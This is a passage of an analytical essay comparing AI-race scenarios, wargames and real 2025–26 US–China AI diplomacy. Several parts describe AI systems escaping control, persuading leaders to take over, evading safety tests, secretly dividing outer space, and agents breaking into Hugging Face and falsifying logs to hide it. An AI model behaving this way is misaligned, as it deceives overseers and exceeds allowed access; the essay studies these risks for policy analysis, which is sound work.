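Kwa argues that the United States has more leverage when it proposes a pause, because its alternative is to carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of the technology. China's alternative is to lose, so it will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China made a counterproposal, but even an economic partner such as Brazil wouldn't support it, because other countries were afraid to oppose Washington. In the second, China could be ahead on safety and put all its resources into compute, but it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that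 didn't care about the risk.

Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more aggressively in the second game. He agrees that its position was rough but would like to see whether a Chinese player who pushed harder for a deal from the start could win. Kwa points out that the game begins only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves China little time.

On the timeline of *AI 2027*, a game that starts nine months before superintelligence would start in March 2027, a month after the theft of Agent-2. A Chinese player would by then have missed the decisions of mid-2026, when the General Secretary chooses how to organise the programme and hears the case for moving against Taiwan. So the game shows that a worried China has few good moves late in a race, but not that it would have had few a year or two earlier.

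Two games also can't show that the identity of the worried government made the difference. Each version was played only once, perhaps with different people, and the AI player's goals may have changed too. Playing both versions several times with the same AI goals would separate these possibilities. Still, the result fits the race ending, where a frightened China offers concessions and gets nowhere. The same group designed the game and wrote the story, so the two aren't independent, but in the game a real person tried to find a way out for China and failed.

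#### Strikes on data centres

In "Optimal China", non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's compute. No such strike happens in either ending of AI 2027, where the Pentagon plans one but never carries it out.

The strikes made Taiwan more important. If the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan adds 5 a month, each month's output equals 5% of the stock. If missiles destroy 80 units, it equals 25% of what is left. Whoever controls the Taiwanese factories could soon have more compute than anyone else. A state that attacked data centres to slow a race might therefore start a war over chip factories, unless the two sides had already agreed what would happen to the factories.

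Kwa suggests that a new kind of AI could have the same effect without any violence. If it were far more efficient but needed a different type of chip, existing chips would lose much of their value, and so would any lead that depended on them.

#### What the AI player did

Both governments in the game came to depend on AI advisers. Kwa concluded that once the systems are good enough, every important person needs one, and the AI can then use any conflict between people to advance its own goals. He thought AI could in effect take over by persuasion without being superhuman, but he wasn't sure that real systems would be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

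In these exercises a person plays the AI, and how easily the AI persuades the other players depends partly on how the group thinks persuasion works. A group that already worries about AI takeover may let the AI player succeed more often than a group of sceptics would. But the AI player in "Optimal China" accepted some ethical limits and still won. The American companies missed the problem because their safety tests mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided.

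Another participant in the discussion of the game objected that the world will probably contain thousands or millions of AI systems with different goals, not a handful. Kokotajlo replied that the game did try to represent this, but compute was very unevenly distributed. Copies of one company's AI made up about 20% of all AI systems at first and slightly more than half at one point, and the five largest groups controlled something like 90% of the compute, money and access to powerful people. He thinks it is reasonable, as a first approximation, to treat the world as having one to four AI factions. For China, this means that catching up with the leading group matters most, and having many smaller systems wouldn't help much.

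### Is Taiwan too quiet?

Taiwan comes up at nearly every stage of *AI 2027*. Party members propose a blockade in 2026, both countries move forces there after the theft, and the hawks raise the issue again in August 2027. In the slowdown ending, China is preparing an invasion in December. It never invades, even though its main weakness is compute and Taiwan's largest chipmaker produces more than 80% of American AI chips. In Intelligence Rising, China invaded in about a third of the most recent games. One reader of Kwa's account thought the capture of Taiwan was rather likely in all but the fastest takeoffs, and that the exercises didn't allow for it enough.

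Whether an invasion would help China depends on how much time is left. Suppose American compute doubles every year, in line with the production trend Kokotajlo and Lifland use, and Taiwan supplies 80% of the new chips. If the supply stopped in August 2027, the American stock in November would be only about 13% smaller than otherwise. In the story, American companies have seven times China's compute in August, so the loss would hardly matter. After two years without the supply, the stock would be 60% smaller.

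An invasion would also reduce China's own chip supply, because its smuggled chips come from Taiwan. On the scenario's timetable, it would risk a war with the United States and barely slow OpenBrain down. This is a good defence of the plot from August 2027 on, but a weaker one for 2026, when nobody in Beijing can know how little time remains. A government that expected the race to last until 2035 would see much more value in taking or destroying the factories.

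An invasion of Taiwan could also happen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a crisis over Taiwanese politics. According to the team's summary of AI 2027, the race could end in war, a deal or effective surrender. The scenario's endings show two kinds of deal, but no version shows a war.

### A thinly drawn China

The American side of AI 2027 has a President, cabinet members, technology advisers, OpenBrain's leaders, a safety team, a whistleblower, Congress and a committee that takes a recorded vote. The Chinese side has a General Secretary, hawks, doves and a company. The party's internal arguments take up a sentence or two, and the reader never learns who wins them or why. Only the American government reaches a point where the story could go either way.

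This limits what readers can learn from the scenario about rival reactions. After the theft in February 2027, China's choices have little effect on the plot. China asks for a treaty or threatens war, and Washington decides whether to respond. That may be accurate for a country with a tenth of the world's compute, but it may also reflect which government the team knows best. A Chinese team working from the same numbers might have found other moves for China.

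The slowdown ending shows the difference most clearly. Both countries suspect that their own AI is deceiving them. The Americans slow down and solve the problem. The Chinese leadership fears falling further behind and orders DeepCent to use a quick method that seems to work but fails. The team's reason is that China has fewer specialists and less time to spare. Still, China's whole outcome depends on one paragraph about wishful thinking.

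China may react too late in AI 2027, where the General Secretary commits to an AI push only in mid-2026, whereas Two Moonshots begins with China making the first move. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the party had been seriously trying to speed up its chip industry all along and had neglected only the software companies. An earlier start would also have helped China less than it might seem. By August 2027 almost all of China's AI compute already goes to DeepCent, and that is still half of OpenBrain's share. Merging the companies a year sooner would have produced better models in the meantime but few extra chips.

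The team did put some work into estimating the starting gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the real gap was longer, since OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and must have had something comparable to R1 earlier. This reasoning supports a gap of several months, though a single pair of models is limited evidence.

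The team's general reply to critics, including those who think it got China wrong, is to invite them to write their own branch from the point where the story first goes wrong. The team says it isn't attached to this version and has explored many others, and it planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. The offer is fair, and it is easier to take up with a scenario this specific than with a general claim about an AI race. But it leaves others to describe Beijing's options.

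### How much the speed decides

In the race ending, AI goes from matching the best human programmers in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. Much of what the governments do follows from how little time this leaves them. In nine months they can't build power stations or chip factories, and they can hardly negotiate and verify a complicated treaty. The American presidential election comes too late to affect the October vote.

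The AI 2027 team thinks progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than their scenario describes. If it were five times slower, the nine months would stretch to almost four years. China could then put more chips into Tianwan, Taiwan's factories would matter more, and diplomats could test monitoring devices before anybody had to rely on them. A new president might also reverse an agreement, as happened in Intelligence Rising. If progress were five times faster, the nine months would shrink to less than two, and a rival that relied on spies might learn of the breakthrough only after it had happened.

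The scenario's claims about how governments would react depend on its claims about technology. But a reader who expects a slower takeoff can reject most of the timetable and still accept the incentives. China would still want a treaty more than the United States would, and the United States would still be tempted to refuse one while it was ahead. A slower takeoff would give both countries more chances to change their minds, but also more time in which they might fight.

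The pressure also depends on one American company having a clear lead. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American competitors trail OpenBrain by only a month.

Larsen and his colleagues have since argued that governments should set the pace of AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), their plan recommends a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, which would stretch development that might otherwise take a year over perhaps a decade. Rodriguez and Cox describe the accompanying scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which such a deal delays superintelligence until 2040. Kwa's first game had a similar premise, and a pause came easily because the American player wanted one from the start. The President in *AI 2027* never wants one while he has a lead to protect, so a plan for a slowdown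 has to explain what would change his mind.

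## Other written scenarios of rival reactions

Other authors have written scenarios in which the American lead is larger or smaller than in *AI 2027*, or in which China leads, and the governments in these scenarios respond differently.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues drafted their scenarios from a review of existing writing, then tested and revised them through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood and say none is a prediction. They sorted them by whether one actor leads AGI development or several race closely, and by who ends up stronger.

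| | Strengthens the United States | Strengthens US adversaries | Weakens both | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the United States has a growing lead in AI. Chinese leaders see American AI improving and American forces changing, while export controls on chips put increasing pressure on China's economy. They fear economic strangulation, a weaker hold on power at home and permanent inferiority to the United States, and conclude that they must act before it is too late. Pavel and colleagues suggest that China might greatly increase its efforts to control Taiwan, including by threatening to take it by force.

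The story stops there. Pavel and colleagues describe a motive for war but not the war itself. Despite the title, nobody uses a nuclear weapon. The scenario belongs to the column where AGI development stops, but they never explain how it stops.

Pavel and colleagues' main precedent is Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, when its government, under American sanctions, chose war over decline. They also cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the Stuxnet operation, but these are weaker evidence for what China would do, because in both a strong state acted against a much weaker one. China's position would be closer to that of Japan, which attacked a stronger state and lost, except that both sides would have nuclear weapons. Pavel and colleagues agree that these weapons and China's trade ties might restrain it, but think these restraints might not be enough if its leaders considered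 AGI decisive.

Chinese leaders may not see AGI that way. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher AI priority for Beijing, but that it is not, and might never be, the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

The scenario also depends on the chip controls working. Pavel and colleagues assume that a state can hold back a rival's AI programme by controlling key parts of the supply chain. If it can't, they expect AGI to spread to many actors, which would probably prevent this war but create other dangers. So the controls that protect the American lead also give China its reason to attack. Washington could reduce the risk of an attack by loosening them, but would give up some of its lead.

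In the Cold War 2 scenario, the controls fail. The United States and China each try to deny the other research and resources, but both end up with roughly equal AGI. They respond by building faster, fielding autonomous drones, ships and submarines, and trying to make other countries dependent on their AI. Neither expects the other to eclipse it, so neither has a reason to plan an attack. The danger is an accident or miscalculation, perhaps between autonomous weapons near Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues suggest "Track Two" diplomacy, in which experts outside government meet to ease tensions, and more openness about AI development.

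A large American lead doesn't cause war in every RAND future. In The New '90s, other countries are more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in using it, but Pavel and colleagues assume that America's adversaries are too weak to challenge it. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China attacks because it can still hope to change the result. This is another example of the commitment problem, in which the danger is greatest shortly before the leader becomes unassailable.

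In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident frightens everyone and leads to a treaty limiting AGI development, but the United States and China both break the limits while inspectors visit their data centres. Verification is patchy, so each watches the other for unexplained scientific breakthroughs or economic growth. Each is tempted to leave the treaty and race openly.

### When China's industry grows faster

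*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) is the most detailed story in which industrial growth sets off the conflict. The author, who worked on AI 2027, wrote it over three Sundays, warns that it isn't well researched, and no longer endorses every detail. The story has two branches, which differ in how quickly AI improves after January 2033, when it becomes able to do all of an AI company's coding.

In this scenario, China starts about 15 years behind in lithography, the technology for printing circuits on chips. In late 2026, it triples government spending on its chip supply chain to $120 billion a year. By 2031, it is mass-producing advanced chips with its own machines, though its quality-adjusted output is still half that of the West and its allies. The author has since become less optimistic about this timetable and now gives China about a 30% chance of meeting or beating it.

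China is also far ahead in robots. By 2032, it has 200 million, at about $2,000 each, and builds another 100 million a year. The United States has 40 million, at about $10,000 each. Robots build China's chip factories and work in them. Chinese chip output starts at half the Western level in 2031 and catches up by early 2034, growing eightfold while Western output grows fourfold.

In the slow branch, AI systems learn on the job, so a country that uses more of them gets better models. China has more robots and researchers and takes the lead in 2034.

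| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2033 | A summit bans some military, biological and chemical uses of AI. Both sides secretly break the agreement, and their spies tell them so. |
| Early 2034 | China overtakes the United States in AI chip production. |
| Late 2034 | The United States, which now expects to lose the race, takes more risks in sabotaging Chinese AI companies. China finds out, blockades Taiwan and retaliates through its spies. The blockade cuts the flow of new chips to the United States by 40%. |
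| April 2035 | China has an AI system that is superhuman at AI research, and the United States is four months behind. |
| By June 2035 | The United States attacks Chinese data centres with drones and robots already inside the country. China completes its superintelligence anyway. |
| Late 2035 | The United States threatens missile strikes, finds that China can shoot down intercontinental missiles, and surrenders. |

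In this story the United States falls behind and behaves much as China does in other scenarios. It also reacts very late, although factories and robots are easy to see from abroad. In 2031, Chinese output figures already implied that China would pass the West within about two and a half years. The laggard in Fearon's theory would have acted then, while its odds were better. The author doesn't explain the delay. American companies were still making enormous profits, and the United States still led in AI itself, so officials may not have felt that they were losing.

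The story's summary describes a war of drones and robots that China wins, but the main text shows little fighting beyond the attacks on data centres. The surrender depends on one very strong assumption, that China's superintelligence directs nearly a billion robots whose number and output double every month. In six months, output would grow 64-fold. *AI 2027* assumes that a robot economy would take about a year to double, so output would grow only about 40% in six months. At that rate, China would be much less likely to have a nationwide missile defence by the end of 2035, and the American threat would still matter.

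In the fast branch, an American company goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about eight months. Chinese spies obtain its algorithms, but those aren't enough, because the company trained its model for more than six months on data from its users. China considers stealing the weights but finds no quick way to do it. It doesn't attack or ask for talks, and the American AI eventually escapes human control. The author argues that a fast takeoff tends to favour the United States, which starts with more computing power, but makes AI harder to control. A slow takeoff gives China time to catch up and everyone more time to work on safety. This is why the story gives China the better-controlled AI. The author doesn't think China is inherently more likely to prevent an AI takeover.

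### If war over Taiwan comes first

In one scenario, China blockades Taiwan in 2034 only because the United States has sabotaged its AI companies. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that China has reasons unrelated to AI for attacking Taiwan and might act on them much sooner.

China is building up its forces and has practised amphibious landings with civilian ferries, and some analysts think its army aims to be ready for a conflict over Taiwan by 2027. Chinese leaders may also believe that slower growth and an ageing population will soon weaken their position, which would give them a motive for preventive war even without AI. When the post appeared, Manifold, a prediction market site, put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post's author, who is neither a China expert nor an experienced forecaster,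 thinks the 22% is a bit high.

When many forecasters expected superintelligence around 2027, an unrelated war seemed unlikely to come first. If superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, there is much more time for such a war to break out beforehand. The post criticises AI forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, for leaving this risk out of their estimates.

A war would almost certainly slow AI progress everywhere by cutting off Taiwan's chips. One estimate cited in the post is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. A much gloomier one is that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The United States might still keep its advantage in compute, since China also relies on Taiwan and Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China. But China's own factories would probably keep running unless they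 were bombed, so the balance would depend on how quickly each country increased domestic production.

China could also gain without invading Taiwan. It might blockade the island or seize outlying islands, then demand looser export controls or access to advanced chipmaking technology in return for peace. An American government that did not take AGI seriously might see this as a minor concession and give China much of what it needs for an AI buildup, without noticing that it had reached a decision point.

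The author also considers what would happen if leaders realised the importance of AGI during the war. Because the two countries would already be fighting, attacks on data centres and chip factories would be a smaller escalation, and cooperation on safety would be much harder. The damage could also delay AGI significantly.

Some readers asked what Taiwan itself would do. One pointed to its cruise missiles and abandoned nuclear weapons programme, and another replied that trying to revive the programme would make war very likely. No one plays Taiwan in Intelligence Rising either, and in the scenarios covered here it is mostly a place that other countries fight over.

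### A Chinese model that matches the American frontier

*China's Mythos Moment*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in July 2026, imagines a much smaller change in the balance. A Chinese company builds a model called GLM 6 that is as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the White House began in effect to decide which frontier models companies could release. The scenario describes three ways Beijing could handle GLM 6.

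In the open-release scenario, the Chinese company Z.ai puts GLM 6's weights online for anyone to download, so Washington sees exactly what China has. Washington complains that Z.ai copied American models and bars government contractors from building on Chinese open models, but thinks a general ban would be pointless. It then presses American companies to release a powerful open model of their own. Beijing is alarmed too, because criminals and terrorists could use GLM 6 against Chinese companies, and it introduces stricter licensing for later models.

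In the **staged release** scenario, ministries and large state companies get GLM 6 first and use it to repair their own systems, while the intelligence services look for flaws to exploit abroad. Officials then keep evaluating the model because nobody wants the blame for releasing it. They allow limited public access only after American models have pulled further ahead.

**Secrecy.** The Chinese government keeps the full model for itself and lets Z.ai publish a weakened version. Part of the arrangement leaks to the press, but outsiders have no proof of what the model can do. Beijing hacks less prepared countries rather than the United States, which has had months to strengthen its defences. Paraguay drops its recognition of Taiwan out of fear, and European companies in the chip supply chain report far more attacks.

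The four writers disagree about which is most likely.

| Writer | Open release | Staged release | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

On average, the four colleagues give staged release 45%, open release about 33% and secrecy about 23%, but these are only guesses. Jordan argues that the benefits to China of releasing such a model are spread thin, while the harm would fall on a security apparatus that doesn't want to share its hacking tools. Irene points to the secrecy around China's nuclear and satellite programmes. She thinks a frontier model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory, because satellites can't show which chips a data centre contains or how heavily it uses them. People might be the hardest part to hide, since China has few star AI researchers and they know one another.

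Washington doesn't sabotage or attack the Chinese project in any of the three scenarios. The Chinese model only equals one that the United States already has, so officials have little reason to fear that they will soon be helpless. They worry more about who else will get the Chinese model. Secrecy could change this, because American officials who heard only rumours about GLM 6 might imagine a lead that China didn't have, and Beijing would find it hard to reassure them without revealing the model.

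### Scenarios that end in a deal

In its follow-up to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project published a story in which a treaty comes after an attack. In the story, which Steven wrote as part of a research training programme, Agent-4 escapes from its makers and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries, including Iran, India and Brazil, accept because they fear that the United States will leave them behind. The United States threatens sanctions and offers 15% of its AI computing power to states that allow inspections, but these countries refuse.

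In December 2027, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained a narrow lead and is tempted to ignore them. Its own AI system, Elara-3, advises a deal, because the AI systems influencing the other governments don't fear retaliation as people do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure, then stops and negotiates. By the end of the month, it has signed a treaty with China and several other countries.

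At first, inspectors can verify the treaty only by crude means. The countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips, which disrupts the economy. Within months, monitoring devices allow data centres to reopen. The AI systems have also made a secret agreement that gives three-quarters of outer space to the two that don't share human goals.

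The story raises the possibility, missing from most of the others, that a third country might strike first. Daniel Kokotajlo found the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" but took it seriously, because similar things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. The story also shows how restraint after an attack can keep talks possible, since Russia and China might have carried out their threats if the United States had retaliated more heavily.

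In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues describe a plan for reaching a deal without a war. They present it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Without a deal, they expect superintelligence in 2030.

The plan starts with a period in the late 2020s when AI disrupts jobs and strengthens cyberattacks, which persuades policymakers that the race is about more than business, according to Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The later steps appear in a Japanese article, ITmedia's *Avoiding the Ruin AI Would Bring Requires a US-China Agreement*:

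- In 2029, the United States and China agree to pause the development of new models, while companies continue to run existing ones.
- By 2030, most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development and makes research fully transparent.
- From 2030 to 2035, members cap AI at the level of top human experts and spread compute and robot production to other countries. By 2035, AI does about 85% of work.
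- From 2035 to 2039, they keep the cap and work on making AI reliably honest and safe.
- From 2040, they relax the limits and allow superintelligence.

The two governments can check compliance because training a frontier model takes so much hardware in one place. Auditors don't need to find every chip; they track large chip shipments and monitor big data centres to confirm that nobody is secretly training a new model. This answers Irene's point that satellites can't show what a data centre is doing, but only if both governments let the auditors in.

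The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also has the world deliberately adopt "mutually assured compute destruction". The name suggests that each side would leave its data centres open to attack by the other, so that neither could break the deal and race ahead. This would be the opposite of the resilience that Mazarr recommends. Vulnerable data centres could make a treaty more credible, but a state that distrusted its rival would be tempted to attack them.

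Critics object to the plan's premise as well as its details. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, and without that danger both governments would have much less reason to stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account, calls the plan a wish list. Its answer to what would change a President's mind is the late-2020s disruption, but a President whose country was ahead might respond to the same disruption by racing harder.

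### What leads to talks and what leads to attack

| Scenario | Who is ahead | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | United States, by a growing margin | China moves against Taiwan, or threatens to, before the gap becomes permanent | War, which the authors don't describe |
| Cold War 2 | Neither | Both race | Rough parity, with a risk of accidental war |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow branch | China from 2034 | American sabotage, then attacks on data centres | American surrender |
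| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast branch | United States | None in time | AI escapes control |
| ChinaTalk's three scenarios | United States, with China reaching an earlier American level | Regulation, competition and hacking of weaker countries | No US–China conflict |
| AI Futures Project follow-up | United States, narrowly | Iranian strike and nuclear threats | Treaty |
| *AI 2040* | A few companies at the frontier | US–China deal in 2029 | Superintelligence delayed until 2040 |

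The size of the lead matters less than whether the trailing side thinks it can still change the result. China attacks in Mushroom Cloud Computing because it expects a permanent disadvantage but doesn't yet have one. In ChinaTalk's scenario, Washington stays calm because it remains ahead.

The speed of AI development affects whether rivals react at all. The fast branch of the 2032 story is over before China can do much, while the slow branch leaves time for a summit, sabotage and war. More time makes both talks and attacks possible, so a slower race is safer only if governments use the time to arrange inspections. In the 2032 story, the failed summit takes place about a year and a half before China builds superintelligence. In *AI 2040*, governments reach a deal in 2029, about a year before someone would otherwise have built it. The governments at the summit had at least as much time, but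 neither trusted the other to comply, and the bans covered uses of AI that are hard to inspect.

Industrial growth determines which side can wait. In the 2032 story, China's factories are growing faster, so it has no need for a war and retaliates openly only after it discovers American sabotage. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China expects its relative power to fall and acts first. If China expected its factories to overtake America's, it would have much less reason to attack Taiwan over AI, and Washington would be under pressure to act before it fell behind.

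The first hostile move tends to bring a second. American sabotage leads to a blockade, then to attacks on data centres. This fits the mutual sabotage in Root's model. The Iranian strike is the exception, since talks follow within weeks. By then, the governments have already seen an AI system escape, and the United States chooses to respond without widening the war.

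## How the imagined reactions compare with events of 2025 and 2026

The United States and China competed over chips in 2025 and 2026, and began formal talks about AI in 2026. Neither has openly attacked the other's AI programme. But most of the scenarios set their crises in 2027 or later, and governments would keep secret some of the responses the scenarios describe.

### Catching up

In *AI 2027*, Beijing nationalises its AI research in mid-2026. No public evidence shows that this has happened. In August 2026, CNAS used four "lenses" to judge how far China was pursuing AGI rather than useful but less capable systems, and concluded that China's approach was a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. DeepSeek, Z.ai and other Chinese developers still build competing models. A merger of their laboratories would probably leave traces, such as well-known researchers leaving their companies,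 but a quiet order to share results might not.

Events may be behind the scenario's schedule. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then revised the figure to "more like 75%" in July 2026. The table below stretches the scenario's dates accordingly, counting from its publication in April 2025.

| Event in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
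|---|---|---|---|
| China commits to the race | Mid-2026 | December 2026 | March 2027 |
| China steals the leading model | February 2027 | September 2027 | February 2028 |
| The American committee votes on slowing down | October 2027 | August 2028 | February 2029 |
| Superintelligence, if America races on | December 2027 | November 2028 | May 2029 |

On the 75% schedule, China's commitment would be due only now. The committee would vote during an American presidential campaign, whereas in the scenario the election comes too late to matter. These dates are rough, because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up AI research, so an early delay could grow. Political decisions also don't follow the same schedule as benchmarks, and a single alarming incident could persuade a government to act early.

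Some of the scenario's other figures for 2026 look reasonable. It has the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also puts the American lead at a matter of months. The scenario puts the cost of all the AI computing equipment in use worldwide at $1 trillion. That total is believable given what the big American companies spend on data centres, although a year's spending can't be compared directly with the cost of equipment accumulated over time.

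The scenario puts Chinese-made chips about three years behind the frontier. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thinks they are "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, since a large gap suggests that American policy is working.

Bessent also said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. In *AI 2027*, China wants every chip it can get and smuggles hundreds of thousands of them. A government that expected AGI within a year or two would presumably buy the H200s now and pursue self-reliance later. The low orders suggest that Beijing expects a longer contest, though Chinese companies may also have had better options.

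One of those options was renting, which lets a Chinese company use advanced American chips in another country's data centre without importing any. Renting also makes China's real share of the world's computing power (12% in the story) hard to estimate. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the department's rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

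The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead and China's account of it didn't mention chips. In RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing, pressure from export controls helps push China towards force. One new restriction is a weak test of that scenario, because the controls would have to threaten China with permanent inferiority, and China's leaders may not think the controls do that.

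American policy was also less consistent than the exercises assume. Washington allowed H200 sales, then restricted rented access. In the same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Intelligence Rising represents the American government as a single team, which leaves little room for one department to delay another.

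### Negotiating

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. These talks began earlier than those in *AI 2027*, where American diplomats are still ignoring Beijing in August 2027, but they cover less.

The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Bessent now leads the American side, though the Treasury wasn't among the departments Sullivan listed for his Situation Room exercise.

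A few days later, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term, which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers only to AI.

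The official American use of "super intelligence" could easily cause the same confusion over definitions that divided the players in Two Moonshots. If the term means any AI, Beijing cannot tell from a promise to discuss its risks whether Washington expects a system far beyond human ability.

#### The incident channel

RAND's players in Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI before the crisis began. The new U.S.-China channel could become one, but Ben Berkowitz of Axios noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it.

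In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel would likely be used if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Agents had already done this elsewhere. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it would take something more serious, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

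His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel would be most valuable when the victim couldn't tell whether an incident was an accident or an attack. But a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, so the other side would want evidence, such as logs. Sharing logs from an American or Chinese laboratory could reveal what its models can do. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

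He also said that each government would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, agree with the other government on a threshold for notification, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Until then, officials can use the channel to exchange messages, but they may not know what has happened inside their own companies.

#### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries compare ways of testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article in Caixin about what the dialogue should cover next, Gilad Abiri similarly thinks the two governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

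Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't defined the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and wouldn't allow it. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

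Bessent added afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither has explained how anyone would check compliance. The agreement he described goes further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

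A human can formally approve a decision that a machine has in effect made. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments set clear limits on which decisions humans must make. The pledge resembles the summit agreement in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which both governments secretly break. Nobody has shown that either real government has broken the pledge, but its terms would make a violation very hard to prove.

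Nothing the United States and China have announced would slow AI development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He says the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore has little reason to accept limits, and China may not want them either if it expects to close the gap. Both can still gain from a hotline because it wouldn't slow their progress.

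The talks also depend on the trade negotiations they are part of, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political shifts in Washington among the threats to better relations. In Intelligence Rising, a change of American president usually disrupted agreements. Trump's party suffered setbacks in the November midterm elections, but Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that this hadn't altered Trump's basic approach to China. The harder test for any agreements will come in 2029, when a new president takes office.

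The United States and China set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Theft and sabotage

By December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed that one state had sabotaged another's AI programme. There is much stronger evidence of theft. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Prosecutors said he stole them while building ties with Chinese companies.

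American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for the same purpose. These accusations come from competitors, and it is hard to say how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model.

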